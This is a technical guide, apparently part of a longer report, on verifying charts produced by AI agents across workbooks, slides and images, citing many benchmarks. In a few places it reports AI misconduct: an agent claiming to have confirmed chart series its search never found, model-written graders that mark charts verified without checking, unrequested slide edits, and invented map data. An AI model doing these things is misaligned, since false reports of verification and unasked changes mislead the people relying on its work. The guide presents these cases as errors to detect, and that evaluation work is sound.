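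Many agents are told to write constants instead of formulas. The spreadsheet instructions in *HybridCUA* call for literal values because openpyxl won't calculate formulas. Under the skill file in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, the agent must compute each value in Python, since a test that reads the cell would otherwise get nothing or the text of a formula. The prompt in *SheetAlign* also favors static values unless the task asks for formulas. Writing constants is a reasonable response to a test that doesn't recalculate, but it leaves the client with a workbook that won't update. A grader who skips recalculation therefore rewards hardcoded values, which this check should catch.

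Asking an agent to find the constants afterwards is unreliable. *SpreadsheetBench 2* tests whether models can repair workbooks with constants hidden in formulas. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models on these tasks, restored 39.5% of the affected cells on average. It also scored highest of the eight on workbooks with mismatched units, at 45.0%.

Excel normally leaves hidden rows out of a chart. If the agent hides the third-quarter row to tidy the sheet, the chart loses that quarter even though its reference still covers all four. *CUA-GYM* reports that a filter set with openpyxl doesn't hide any rows until somebody opens the file in LibreOffice, so the chart can change after the grader reads the XML and before the reader sees it. The grader should open and render a copy, then count the plotted points. Excel can also filter out a whole series without hiding its column. The file then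 keeps the series in an extension block, but the chart doesn't draw it.

A chart's `c:dispBlanksAs` setting controls whether a blank cell leaves a gap, is plotted as zero or is bridged by a line between the neighbouring points. If the fourth quarter has no figure yet, a gap ends the revenue line at Q3, while a zero makes revenue appear to fall to nothing. The setting doesn't help with a formula that returns empty text, which Excel plots as zero. The comparison program in *SheetAlign* counts empty text and a missing value as equal, which is fine for grading cells, but a chart check has to distinguish them.

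Excel stores dates as a count of days, so 31 March 2025 is 45747. If a label loses its date format, that number appears on the axis. If the agent includes the date column among the values, the chart gains a series of roughly 45,700 and the revenue bars shrink to almost nothing. Converting the chart labels and source cells to dates before comparing them avoids flagging differences that are only in format. Some older workbooks, mostly from Macs, count from 1904 instead of 1900, which moves every date by 1,462 days.

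A unit error usually affects a whole series. If every plotted value is exactly 1,000 times its source, the agent has probably confused thousands with millions, and the grader should report one fault rather than one for each value. A constant factor may also be legitimate, because an axis can display values in millions while the file stores them in dollars. Percentage formats can also cause errors, because they display 0.078 as 7.8% but 7.8 as 780%.

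When the chart refers to a file that the grader doesn't have, the cached values may be right, but the grader can't confirm them from the deliverable. If the agent can't supply the file, the grader should mark the values as unverified. `#REF!` is worse. It means that the cells no longer exist, usually because somebody deleted the rows or the sheet. The chart may look normal until a program tries to refresh it.

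All of these checks compare the chart with the cells, so they will pass a chart of the wrong year's revenue if the cells hold the wrong year's figures too.

### Which programs save cached values

A missing or odd cache can come from the software that wrote the file. The common tools differ:

| Program | Result saved in formula cells | Values cached in a new chart |
|---|---|---|
| openpyxl | None | None |
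| XlsxWriter | 0, unless the code supplies a result | Yes, from the data the code wrote |
| python-pptx | Not applicable; it writes plain numbers to the embedded workbook | Yes |
| Excel, LibreOffice | Calculated result | Yes |

If openpyxl made the revenue chart, a program that reads only the chart's cache finds no values, though Excel will still draw the chart correctly from the cells. XlsxWriter can cause a worse error. When a chart plots formula cells and the code hasn't supplied their results, the library stores zeros both as the cells' results and in the chart's cache. A grader that reads the cache then sees revenue of 0 in every quarter, while an Excel user sees 102, 104, 107 and 110.

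In both cases the grader should open a copy in Excel, save it, and read the new cache before deciding anything is wrong. The original cache is still worth recording, since some viewers will draw the chart from it. The opposite problem arises when openpyxl changes cells in an existing workbook and saves it, because the chart can keep its old cached values.

Libraries change between versions, so the table may not match the installed one. To test it, create a chart from two cells, unzip the file and look for `numCache` in the chart part. Repeat the test with formulas in the cells.

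### When a search finds nothing

The agent in *SpreadsheetBench 2* that claimed to have confirmed four series, even though its search had found nothing, was making a stacked column chart of quarterly sales of two product types in 2022 and 2023. The columns had to be grouped by year, with the two types stacked in each. openpyxl has no such chart type, so the agent laid one bar chart over another on a second axis. It considered whether the bars would overlap and decided that they wouldn't.

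The agent's text search failed, and openpyxl listed only some of the series. The agent also tried the benchmark's spreadsheet viewer, which shows only cells. None of the three confirmed the chart. The finished chart met 3 of 23 criteria. Its title was wrong, its columns overlapped and some of its values were incorrect.

The six-step comparison would have revealed the incorrect values but not the overlap, because two bars can have correct values and still cover each other. Finding the overlap requires looking at the rendered chart.

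The agent had just made a bar chart, so the empty search result should have been a warning that the search was probably faulty. A grader can guard against this by first running each search on a file known to contain a chart. It should also record what it expected and what it found, for example "4 series expected, 2 read", and treat any shortfall as an incomplete check.

The grader's code should meet the same standard, because code written by a language model can report a chart as verified without checking it, just as the agent being graded can. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang and colleagues scan every scoring program before using it. They reject any that sets a flag such as `chart_verified = True` without calculating anything, or that gives credit merely because a file exists.

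### Charts that an edit should leave alone

In an editing task, the agent changes part of an existing deck, so the grader has to check both the charts that should change and the ones that shouldn't. Comparing the files byte by byte doesn't work, because PowerPoint rewrites some attributes every time it saves.

Kim, Jung and Choo (2026) describe a more practical comparison in *EditPPT*. Their benchmark has 183 editing tasks on 28 decks made by people. On every slide that a task should change, they label each shape as a *target*, which must change, *acceptable*, which may change in stated ways, or *forbidden*, which must stay the same. A program then compares each shape's properties in the original and edited files, including position, text, formatting, tables, pictures and charts. It ignores spell-check and language tags, movements of less than one point (1/72 inch), and size changes in text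 boxes that PowerPoint resizes automatically. It counts any other difference in the properties it compares as a change.

To test this list, Kim and colleagues saved all 28 decks again without editing them, once through PowerPoint and once through python-pptx. The program flagged none of the 10,024 shapes. They used an earlier version of the program, and the test covers only false alarms. To check that the program would notice one altered value in a chart, a grader should change a cached value from 110 to 118 in a copy and confirm that the comparison reports it.

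In a more revealing test, they scored four systems' results on 34 tasks twice, reading the decks with a different program each time. The two readings agreed on 91.6% of decisions about whether a slide had unrequested changes, and the disagreements exposed three errors in the scoring program. This is a good reason to read at least a sample of charts with a second tool.

For each chart that should stay the same, the grader can start by comparing the chart part and the embedded workbook with the originals. If both are identical byte for byte, the data hasn't changed. If they differ, the grader should parse them and compare the series references, cached values, axis settings, label text and workbook cells. A chart can look different even if its chart part is identical, because charts often take their colours and fonts from the deck's theme. Kim and colleagues handle inherited formatting by comparing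 the values the slide displays, not the attributes in the file.

Unrequested changes are common enough to justify the check. When Claude Code edited the decks with Sonnet 5, it made such changes on 6.1% of the slides where it found the right objects. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, it made them on 15.3%. Kim and colleagues' system, which limits the model to a fixed set of editing tools, made them on 2.4% and 2.0% with the same two models. These figures cover every kind of object, so the rate for charts alone could be higher or lower.

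An edit can also change too much of the chart it targets. One task asks for a new title and a range of 0 to 50 on a chart's vertical axis. The edit should leave the plotted series alone, and the benchmark gives only partial credit if a target changes in ways the request doesn't allow.

It is harder to decide which charts should stay unchanged, because one edit can require updates to several charts. Correcting the fourth-quarter figure, for example, affects every chart that plots that cell. A rule against changing any chart the request doesn't name would penalize the agent for making necessary updates. Before labelling the shapes, the grader should use the series references to find every chart that depends on the edited cells and mark those charts as targets.

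## Read the values of a chart that is only a picture

A picture chart stores no data series, so the grader has to recover its values before comparing them with the data. The table lists five ways to do this, from most to least reliable. The choice depends on what the agent handed over with the image. The last column gives each method's precision for a revenue chart whose vertical axis runs from 0 to 120 over 400 pixels, with labels in whole millions.

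| Route | What it needs | Precision, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the plotting code | The code and its data file | Full stored precision |
| Read vector coordinates | A PDF or SVG version | Better than 0.01 |
| Read printed data labels | Labels on the chart | 0.5, but only for the text |
| Measure marks against the axis | A readable axis | About 0.6 |
| Ask a model for the table | Any image | Often several units, and hard to predict |

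### Rerun the plotting code

A grader that has the agent's plotting code and data file can run the code and read the values from the *figure object*, the in-memory structure that the plotting library uses to draw the image. In Matplotlib, the bars are in `ax.patches`, and `get_height()` returns each plotted value at full precision. For a line, `get_xydata()` returns the points. Plotly keeps the values in `fig.data`. The program that grades repaired charts in *VisAudit* works in much the same way.

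Nobody has vetted the code, so the grader should run it in an isolated environment without network access. The program also has to read the figure before the script closes it. One way is to replace Matplotlib's save function with a version that records the bars and then saves the image as usual.

Rerunning the code shows what it draws now, which may differ from the picture in the deck. For example, if the agent plotted the draft figures and somebody later corrected the data file, the rerun gives 110 while the slide still shows 118. The grader should therefore lay the new image over the delivered one and look for differences such as a bar top that has moved by 27 pixels. Slight differences in fonts are normal.

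Some models can write plotting code from an image alone. *De-rendering, Reasoning, and Repairing Charts with Vision-Language Models* (Bonás, Sinnona and colleagues, 2026) uses one called ChartCoder and reports that it struggles with scans and other charts that didn't come from code. The model estimates the numbers it puts in the code, so they are no more reliable than those you would get by asking a model for the table.

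### Read vector coordinates

In an SVG file or a vector PDF, every bar has numerical coordinates. SVG coordinates increase downwards, so the tick for 0 might be at 420 and the tick for 120 at 20, which makes each unit worth 120 / 400 = 0.3. A bar whose top is at 53.333 is then 366.667 units tall, and its value is 366.667 × 0.3 = 110.0. The top of a bar for 110.4 would be at 52.000, so the coordinates show a difference that is not visible on screen.

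The program has to apply any scaling or shifting that the file specifies before it uses the coordinates. Matplotlib by default saves SVG text, including tick labels, as outlines, so the grader may have to read the tick values from the rendered image. Long lines may have fewer points than the data, because plotting libraries sometimes drop points that make no visible difference.

A slide that seems to contain an ordinary image is still worth checking for a vector version, because PowerPoint stores an inserted SVG next to a PNG copy. A search that stops at the PNG misses the better source. The same arithmetic works for the rectangles of a drawn chart.

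### Read printed labels and bar heights separately

Printed data labels are easy to read but, as with native charts, a check that reads only the labels will miss a bar labelled 110 but drawn at 118. In Matplotlib, this mismatch can happen when the code adds labels with `ax.text`, which prints whatever text it is given, instead of `ax.bar_label`, which prints the bars' own values by default.

Asking a VLM for "the fourth-quarter value" invites this mistake. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, argue that models mostly recognize printed text in charts and reason little about the geometry. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that VLMs tend to trust text over an image when the two conflict. The text in that study accompanied the image rather than being printed inside a chart, so the finding is only indirect evidence that models favor a chart's printed text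 over its geometry.

The grader should therefore transcribe each bar's label and separately estimate the bar's height, either by measuring pixels or by showing a model a copy of the chart without its labels. He, Peng and colleagues (2026) made such copies of real charts in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* by covering each label with the background colour and then restoring the hidden areas from the surrounding pixels. A grader who does this has to leave the bar tops intact.

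The next step is to compare both readings with the reference value of 110. If the label and the height are both 118, the agent probably plotted the draft. If only the height is 118, somebody probably corrected the text but not the data.

Stacked bars need more care because a label may give the total of the stack instead of the value of one segment. *PlotPick* (2026), which tests models on scientific figures, found this confusion in the reference data of an existing benchmark. Measuring heights can cause the same confusion. He and colleagues point out that clicking on the upper segment in WebPlotDigitizer, a widely used measuring tool, returns the cumulative height, so the user has to subtract the segments below.

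### Measure the marks against the axis

To measure a chart, the grader first calibrates the axis with two ticks of known value. Suppose tick v₀ is at pixel row y₀ and tick v₁ is at row y₁, with rows counted downwards. The scale in units per pixel is

s = (v₁ − v₀) / (y₀ − y₁)

and a bar whose top is at row y has the value

v = v₀ + s × (y₀ − y)

On the revenue chart, s is 120 / 400, or 0.3. Bars of 110 and 118 differ in height by 8 / 0.3, or about 27 pixels, which is easy to see. Bars of 110.0 and 110.4 differ by about 1.3 pixels, which is within the measurement error.

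How large that error is depends on how precisely the grader can place an edge. Call this *e* pixels. Misplacing the bar top changes the value by up to *e* × s. Misplacing the two ticks adds up to *e* × s more, as long as the bar top lies between them. The largest reading error is therefore

E = 2 × *e* × s

With *e* at one pixel, E is 0.6. The tolerance can't be smaller than E, or the check will fail some correct bars. A wrong bar is also subject to reading error, so one that is off by *d* may appear to be off by only *d* − E. The check is certain to catch it only if *d* − E is greater than E, which means that the error has to exceed

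2E = 4 × *e* × s

For the revenue chart, the smallest error the check is certain to catch is 1.2. It will catch the stale 118, and it will catch a swap of the third and fourth quarters, since they differ by 3. It may miss an error between 0.6 and 1.2. If the reference value is itself rounded, the tolerance and the smallest error certain to be caught both increase by A, the display allowance from the tolerance rule for native charts. For figures in whole millions, A is 0.5, so the smallest error certain to be caught rises to 1.7.

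| Axis | Pixels | Units per pixel | Errors certain to be caught, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 120 | 400 | 0.3 | Over 1.2 |
| 0 to 120 | 1,600 | 0.075 | Over 0.3 |
| 100 to 120 | 400 | 0.05 | Over 0.2 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 300 | 3.33 | Over 13.3 |

The second row shows why it's better to measure the image stored in the file than a screenshot of the slide, which often has fewer pixels. Enlarging the screenshot doesn't help, because it adds pixels without adding detail. The third row shows that starting the axis at 100 makes the bars easier to measure, even though it exaggerates growth for a reader.

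Readings are more accurate when the ticks used for calibration are far apart. If the grader uses the ticks for 0 and 20 instead of 0 and 120, a one-pixel error in locating a tick grows as the scale is extended to higher values. At a height of 110, the largest reading error rises from 0.6 to 3.3. On a logarithmic axis, the grader applies the same formula to the logarithms of the tick values. Compression can blur an edge over several pixels, in which case *e* should be larger than one.

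Measuring by hand is slow when a chart has many points, but a model can make the first estimates. He and colleagues built a prototype that places a model's estimates on the chart image as movable markers. The user calibrates the axes, looks for markers that miss their bar or line, and drags them into place. Twelve participants each checked 24 real charts, and an experimenter confirmed that every point was right to the pixel before letting them move on. Participants took about 31 seconds for a chart with six points and 33 seconds for one with fifteen, which is fast enough for a person to check every picture chart in a typical deck.

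### Ask a model for the table

A *chart-to-table model* takes an image of a chart and writes out its data as text. *DePlot* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used early one. Previous systems combined text recognition, object detection and rules written for each type of chart, whereas DePlot is a single model with 282 million parameters that generates the table cell by cell. Liu and colleagues trained it on synthetic and real charts paired with their tables, so that a language model could answer questions about a chart from the table alone.

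DePlot was less accurate on charts unlike those it was trained on. Its score for matching the true table was 94.2% on a standard test set, but 78% on ten charts from an unfamiliar source. Text near the chart caused errors, and cropping the image helped. Cropping is still a sensible precaution. General-purpose vision-language models can now convert a chart into a table with a one-line prompt.

### Score an extracted table

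Research on these models relies on two scores. *Relative number set similarity* (RNSS) compares the extracted numbers with the true ones and ignores the labels. The distance between an extracted number p and a true number t is |p − t| / |t|, capped at 1. RNSS pairs the numbers to minimize the total distance, divides that total by the size of the larger set, and subtracts the result from 1.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues proposed *relative mapping similarity* (RMS) as a replacement. It keeps each number with its row and column headers, and pairs extracted entries with true entries by how closely their headers match. Each pair scores (1 − header distance) × (1 − value distance), where any value distance above a threshold, usually 10%, counts as 1. *Precision* is the total score divided by the number of extracted entries, and *recall* is the total score divided by the number of true entries.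 The usual summary, RMS-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

Here are both scores for four faulty readings of the revenue chart, with all headers correct:

| Extracted values, Q1 to Q4 | Fault | RNSS | RMS-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102, 104, 107, 118 | Q4 is 7.3% too high | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 102, 104, 107, 122 | Q4 is 10.9% too high | 0.973 | 0.750 |
| 102, 104, 110, 107 | Q3 and Q4 swapped | 1.000 | 0.986 |
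| 102, 104, 107 | Q4 missing | 1.000 | 0.857 |

RNSS gives a full score to a table with two quarters swapped and to one with a quarter missing. RMS gives both tables a lower score. Its scores also correlated better with the ratings six annotators gave to 50 extracted tables, at 0.87 compared with 0.46 for RNSS.

But neither score can show whether a chart is correct. The stale 118 lowers the score by less than two points out of 100 because the other three bars are correct, and in a longer series it would lower it even less. *EpiCurveBench* (2026), which tests models on charts of disease cases over time, found that RMS barely distinguished four general-purpose models, with scores within 4.8 points of each other. A grader should use these scores to choose an extraction method, then judge each chart by the value with the largest error.

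Relative error also penalises misreadings of small bars more heavily. An error of 8 is 7% of a bar of 110 but 80% of a bar of 10, although it looks the same on the page. *Assessing Y-Axis Influence* (2026) proposes dividing the error by a fifth of the interval between major ticks. With ticks every 20, the unit is 4, so an error of 8 is two units on either bar. This measure is suitable for judging what a reader could see. The tolerance for deciding whether the number is acceptable to the client should still be in dollars or per cent.

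### How accurate current models are

Models now get the layout of a table right much more often than its numbers. He et al. asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract 200 charts, and the rows and columns were correct in 97% of them. They then drew 50 other charts twice, with and without data labels. When the model extracted the whole table, its average error was 1.3% with labels and 7.2% without. The draft's 118 is 7.3% above the correct 110, so the model's average error on an unlabelled chart is about as large as the error the grader is looking for.

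Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, compared ChartQA, an older set of real charts that often have printed values, with a new set drawn without any. These are the RMS-F1 scores out of 100:

| Model | ChartQA, often labelled | New set, no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8 | 51.3 |
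| DePlot | 88.3 | 23.1 |

The new charts also have about seven times as many data points, so missing labels don't explain the whole drop. Scores also vary by chart type. On the new set, GPT-5.1 scored 67.9 on grouped bars and 29.5 on area charts. Models with similar scores on labelled charts can score very differently on unlabelled ones, so ChartQA scores are a poor basis for a grader's choice of model.

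Newer models are better. *PlotGround* (2026), published in October, tests them on real scientific figures with known source data. GPT-5.6 Sol read 87.5% of values to within 5% and 73.8% to within 2%, while Claude Opus 5 managed 77.1% and 60.2%. Price was a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-5.6 Luna beat Claude Opus 5 at about 4% of the cost per question. If errors were independent, a model that reads 73.8% of values to within 2% would read all the bars in a four-bar chart that accurately only 30% of the time. A plain column chart is probably easier to read than a scientific figure, but a grader who failed every chart where the model's reading differed from the data by more than 2% would still reject many correct charts.

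People also make errors when they read charts by eye. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, which used charts without printed values, people came within 2% of the true value for 78.6% of questions, compared with 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Exact agreement is rarer, and in *ChartArena* (2026) the exact-match score on numeric charts was only about a quarter of the score with a generous tolerance.

Models can have particular trouble reading the axis. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) tested two small open models on 5,932 questions about simple bar charts, and both gave the exact value over 97% of the time. The study then altered the charts and counted how often each model read both the original and the altered version correctly. The models did so for about 95% of the pairs when a bar's height was changed, but for only 72% and 85% when the scale of the axis was changed. It is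 safer to have the model report the tick values and the pixel positions of the ticks and bar tops, and have a program calculate the bars' values from them.

He and colleagues also list errors that graders can watch for. Models smooth over sudden spikes in line charts, misjudge pie slices larger than half, lose their place after a bar of zero height, and miscount the digits in large axis values. Values near the end of a long table tend to be less accurate than those at the start.

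Such errors carry over into any check that uses the extracted table. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' accuracy on questions about non-misleading charts fell by up to 8.5 percentage points when extracted tables replaced the charts. The models it tested are now old, but the grader should still keep the image and go back to it whenever a later check fails.

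### When the reading is uncertain

Running the extraction several times gives a rough measure of uncertainty. Berkane and colleagues take the median of up to 20 readings for each cell and use the spread to flag doubtful cells. On their unlabelled charts, a wider spread went with lower accuracy, but the correlation was modest (between −0.30 and −0.37). A model that misreads the axis the same way every time will show no spread, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that the values are correct.

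The grader should first decide how large an error would matter to the client, then compare it with the smallest error that the measurement is certain to catch. If the measurement is precise enough, widening the tolerance to E only stops the check from failing correct bars. On the 400-pixel revenue chart, a tolerance of 0.6 still catches the 118.

Suppose the same revenue appears as a short bar on an axis that runs from 0 to 1,000 over 300 pixels. The reading error is up to 6.7, so a tolerance wide enough for correct bars could also pass a bar drawn at 118. The grader should therefore ask for the data file or the plotting code. Even if the file contains 110, the picture may show a different value, because the agent may have corrected the file after drawing the chart. To check, the grader should replot the data with the same axis and image size and compare the two images, which can reveal a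 difference of two or three pixels that a single measurement might miss.

A reading sometimes differs from the reference value because the reference is wrong. *PlotPick* found errors in the reference data for eight benchmark figures by looking at cases where several models' readings differed from the reference, then checking each case by eye. If independent readings agree with each other but not with the reference, the grader should recheck the reference before failing the chart.

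When a criterion remains unverifiable, the grader should record the reading, its error and the reason. For the short bar, the entry might be "Q4 reads 113 ± 7, reference 110, cannot rule out 118". Someone with access to the data can then settle the question without measuring the chart again.

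## Check that the plotted numbers were the right ones to plot

If the agent copied 118 from the draft accounts into the workbook, the revenue chart will pass the series-to-cell comparison, and the error will show up only when the workbook is checked against the final accounts.

Agents can also plot the wrong data when they have the right documents. *DEEPCHART*, Tang and colleagues' benchmark of charts made from long documents, gives three examples. In the first, a model extracted the correct experimental data from a scientific paper but left out part of the statistical calculation. In the second, a model received a company's annual filings for only some years and assumed that only those years had data, although each filing reports two or three years. In the third, a model was asked for the top-ranked entities in a report but plotted the ones mentioned first. A chart with any of these errors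 could still match its cells exactly.

### Build the reference values

It's best to build the reference values before opening the agent's workbook. A grader who has already seen 118 there may stop looking once the draft accounts seem to confirm it. There are four steps:

1. Write down what the chart should show: the measure, the entity, the periods, the unit, any filter or grouping, and which version of the figures counts.
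2. List every source value the chart needs, with its document, page, label and unit.
3. Write a script that calculates the derived values from that list, without looking at the agent's code or formulas.
4. Compare the agent's source values with the list, and its plotted values with the script's output.

For the revenue chart, the intent might be "group revenue for each quarter of 2025, in $ million, from the final accounts". Each part of that description rules out a plausible mistake, such as plotting the parent company's revenue or the previous year's. The four values in the list are 102, 104, 107 and 110. The bars show these values directly, and the script calculates the growth rate in the title as 110 / 102 − 1, or 7.8%.

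The intent should also include the formula for any ratio that people calculate in more than one way. *DEEPCHART* includes a sample request for Amazon's cash conversion cycle, roughly the number of days between paying suppliers and collecting from customers, but the request doesn't include a formula. The reference solution uses annual averages of the balances, but an analyst could reasonably use year-end balances and get different numbers. If the client hasn't chosen a formula, the grader should accept any standard one that the agent states and applies correctly.

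Missing values belong on the reference list too. *Multimodal DeepResearcher* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that researches a topic on the web and writes a report with charts. The system's most common error was overlapping elements, which anyone can see, but it also invented data. On one map, the model coloured regions red without adequate data for them. Marking those regions "no data" on the reference list would expose the error. If the list had only the known values, the grader would have nothing to compare the red regions with.

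The grader can misread a document as easily as the agent can, so a second person should check the list. For *DEEPCHART*, one expert built each set of reference values, and another confirmed that the documents supported the source values and that the script reproduced the derived ones. Language models could help draft the code, but the experts had to verify it. Comparing totals is a quick extra check, though it won't catch values swapped between two quarters. The four quarters should add up to 423, the annual revenue in the accounts, but with the draft figure they would add up to 431.

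These checks take time when a chart depends on many inputs. The financial tasks in *DEEPCHART* average about 83 source values for 18 values in the final chart data. A grader who can't check every source value should start with the ones that affect the chart's main message.

### Find where the error entered

Comparing only the final numbers shows that something is wrong but not where. The grader can find out by running the reference script twice, once on the reference values and once on the agent's own source values. Here are four possible results for the growth rate, which should be 7.8%:

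| Agent's Q1 and Q4 | Agent's growth rate | Script run on the agent's values | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102, 118 | 15.7% | 15.7% | Wrong source value |
| 102, 110 | 7.3% | 7.8% | Wrong calculation (divided by Q4) |
| 102, 118 | 13.6% | 15.7% | Both |
| 10.2, 11.0 | 7.8% | 7.8% | Both source values too small by a factor of 10 |

In the last row, the growth rate is right even though both source values are wrong, so a grader who checked only the growth rate would miss the errors. An agent that copied from the wrong document also needs different feedback from one that divided by the wrong quarter's value.

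The grader needs the agent's source values for this comparison, but a finished deck may contain only the plotted ones. The task should ask for a data file that lists each source value with the document and page it came from. Without that file, the grader can still compare the plotted values with the reference values, but will have to guess the cause of any difference.

### Charts that look better than their data

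*DEEPCHART* compares models' numbers with reference values at both stages. Its 1,482 tasks are based on 724 requests, some of which are repeated with different amounts of surrounding text. The documents are scientific papers, US companies' annual 10-K filings, and reports on start-ups and their markets. The text tasks average about 220,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the start-up reports average 218 pages.

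Each task has three stages. In *Extract*, the model finds the source values. In *Reason*, it calculates the values to plot. It does both in a Python script that saves the two sets of numbers in a file. In *Visualize*, the model takes that file and writes the plotting code. The benchmark reports four scores:

- The source data score measures how well the extracted values match the reference values.
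- The derived data score does the same for the calculated values.
- The visual accuracy score is the share of yes/no questions about the finished chart that a VLM judge answers with "yes".
- The execution rate is the share of tasks in which the plotting code produces a valid image.

Both data scores are F1 scores. Like RMS-F1, they combine precision and recall, but each number either matches a reference number or doesn't.

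The visual questions cover the chart's required elements, its readability and the relationships in its data. For data relationships, the model writing the questions is instructed to ask about trends, order and relative size, and to avoid exact values. A revenue chart with the stale 118 would therefore pass "Does revenue rise every quarter?" and "Is the fourth bar the tallest?" The judge is reliable on the questions it gets. Its answers matched people's on 94.1% of 2,339 items.

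These are some of the results on financial tasks, in the version where models received only the tables they needed:

| Model | Execution rate | Source data | Derived data | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Claude 4.5 Opus has the highest visual score of the eight models in this setting, but its derived data score is less than half that of Gemini 3 Flash. A grader who looked only at the charts would pick the wrong model. The gap between 0.57 and 0.18 is harder to interpret, because one is a share of questions and the other a measure of matching numbers, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the good-looking charts were wrong.

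Calculation was the main difficulty in the scientific papers. When given only the necessary data, models averaged 0.69 for source values and 0.24 for derived ones. Long documents made both stages harder. On a sample of 50 financial tasks with complete filings, the average source score was 0.17, compared with 0.39 on the full set when models received only the relevant tables. Some of that drop may be because the test cut off documents that were too long for a model, which may have removed tables it needed.

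Most of the models in the text tasks date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Tang and colleagues set reasoning effort to low wherever they could and did not let the models review their work. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent plots wrong numbers. The reversed ranking will stay useful as evidence for longer, because it comes from what the visual questions leave out.

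### What the data scores miss

The data scores have a blind spot of their own. The scoring program collects every number in the model's file and pairs it with a reference number, ignoring the labels. Two numbers match if they differ by no more than 0.01%. Applied to the revenue chart, that rule gives these scores:

| Values the agent saved, Q1 to Q4 | Fault | Source data score |
|---|---|---|
| 102, 104, 110, 107 | Q3 and Q4 swapped | 1.00 |
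| 102, 104, 107, 118 | Q4 from the draft | 0.75 |
| 102, 104, 107 | Q4 missing | 0.86 |
| 102, 104, 107, 110, plus 118 | Draft figure saved as well | 0.89 |
| 102,000, 104,000, 107,000, 110,000 | None; values in $ thousand | 0.00 |

The swapped quarters get full marks, as they did with the older RNSS score for extracted tables. If the task also asks for growth since Q1, the swap changes that figure to 4.9% and lowers the derived data score. If the chart plots only revenue, the benchmark relies on the visual questions to catch the error. A question about whether revenue rises every quarter would catch it. But each chart gets only two or three questions about its data, so a swap between two of 50 companies could easily go unnoticed.

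Correct work can also fail under this rule. The exact growth rate is 7.843%, so an agent that saves 7.8 is off by about 0.5% and gets no credit, even though its figure is right to one decimal. An agent that uses a different but acceptable formula for a financial ratio will usually fail too.

On the start-up reports, all eight models scored higher on derived values than on the source values behind them. A model can't normally calculate the right answer from the wrong inputs, so the source score probably depends partly on which inputs the model chose to save. Tang and colleagues describe the data scores as approximate and say they ignored labels because models organize their files in very different ways.

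A grader checking one chart doesn't have to make that compromise. The reference list already has an entity, a measure and a period for each value, so a program can match values on all three, convert the units, and then apply the tolerance rule used for native charts. This catches the swapped quarters and accepts the revenue given in thousands.

### Use precise yes/no checks

A checklist can cover errors in selecting or calculating the numbers when a full set of reference values would take too long to compile. Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, used one to grade charts of official data from Statistics Netherlands. They wrote 25 requests and scored each result by hand on 22 yes/no items: 8 about the visual design, 7 about the code and 7 about the data.

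One request was for the regional distribution of newborn boys and girls in the Caribbean Netherlands. Only one of the four models in the published example got it right:

| Model | What it plotted | Visual items met (of 8) | Data items met (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Births by year | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | One average for the whole territory | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | Births by year, as a line chart | 7 | 3 |
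| o1-High | Births by region | 8 | 7 |

The three wrong charts each lost only one visual point, although they show data for a different question. The data items distinguish them from the correct chart, but not consistently. On the checklist, Llama 3.1 passes for correct aggregation even though it grouped the births by year instead of by region, and Claude 3.5 passes for covering the whole request even though its chart has no regions. The question "Is the aggregation correct?" leaves too much to the judgment of the person answering. It would be better to ask "Does the chart show a separate value for boys and girls in each region?", because that question comes straight from the intent and has a clear answer.

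The checklist treats hard-coded values as a fault when the script should read them from the data. If an agent's script contains `revenue = [102, 104, 107, 118]`, a reader can't tell where the numbers came from. The models in *DEEPCHART* had to type source values into their scripts because the numbers came from documents. A grader should accept values typed from documents if each has a recorded source, but not when the agent could have read them from a table.

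Across all 25 requests, each of the eight basic models scored lowest on data. The best, o1-High, scored 7.37 out of 10 on data. Adding advice on chart design raised its visual score from 7.50 to 7.80, but its data score fell to 7.03. Claude 3.7 reached 9.43 on data when it could run its code, look at the chart and revise it. Suleymanli and colleagues didn't test Claude 3.7 without those steps, so part of the improvement may come from the newer model. All of these models are now well over a year old.

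Even the 9.43 doesn't directly measure whether the charts used the right tables, because none of the seven data items directly covers that. Before any model drew a chart, a separate search program chose a table by comparing the request with descriptions of thousands of tables. The correct table ranked first for only 36% of the requests, and the researchers used the top result every time, though they considered most of the alternatives good substitutes. A grader should add an item on whether the table was the right one and put it first, since correct filtering and aggregation can't fix a chart made from the wrong table.

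### Check charts that cite web sources

*Deep research* systems search the web and write long reports with citations. They don't work from a fixed set of documents, so the grader has to start with the sources each chart cites.

*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in a benchmark of 100 research tasks. A model compares each chart's content with the text of the cited web pages and counts the contradictions. Each chart starts with 10 points and loses one per contradiction, down to a minimum of 1. A chart without a usable source gets 0. Systems' average scores, scaled to 100, ranged from 5.75 for Grok-4.1-Thinking DeepSearch to 78.63 for a version of the researchers' own system.

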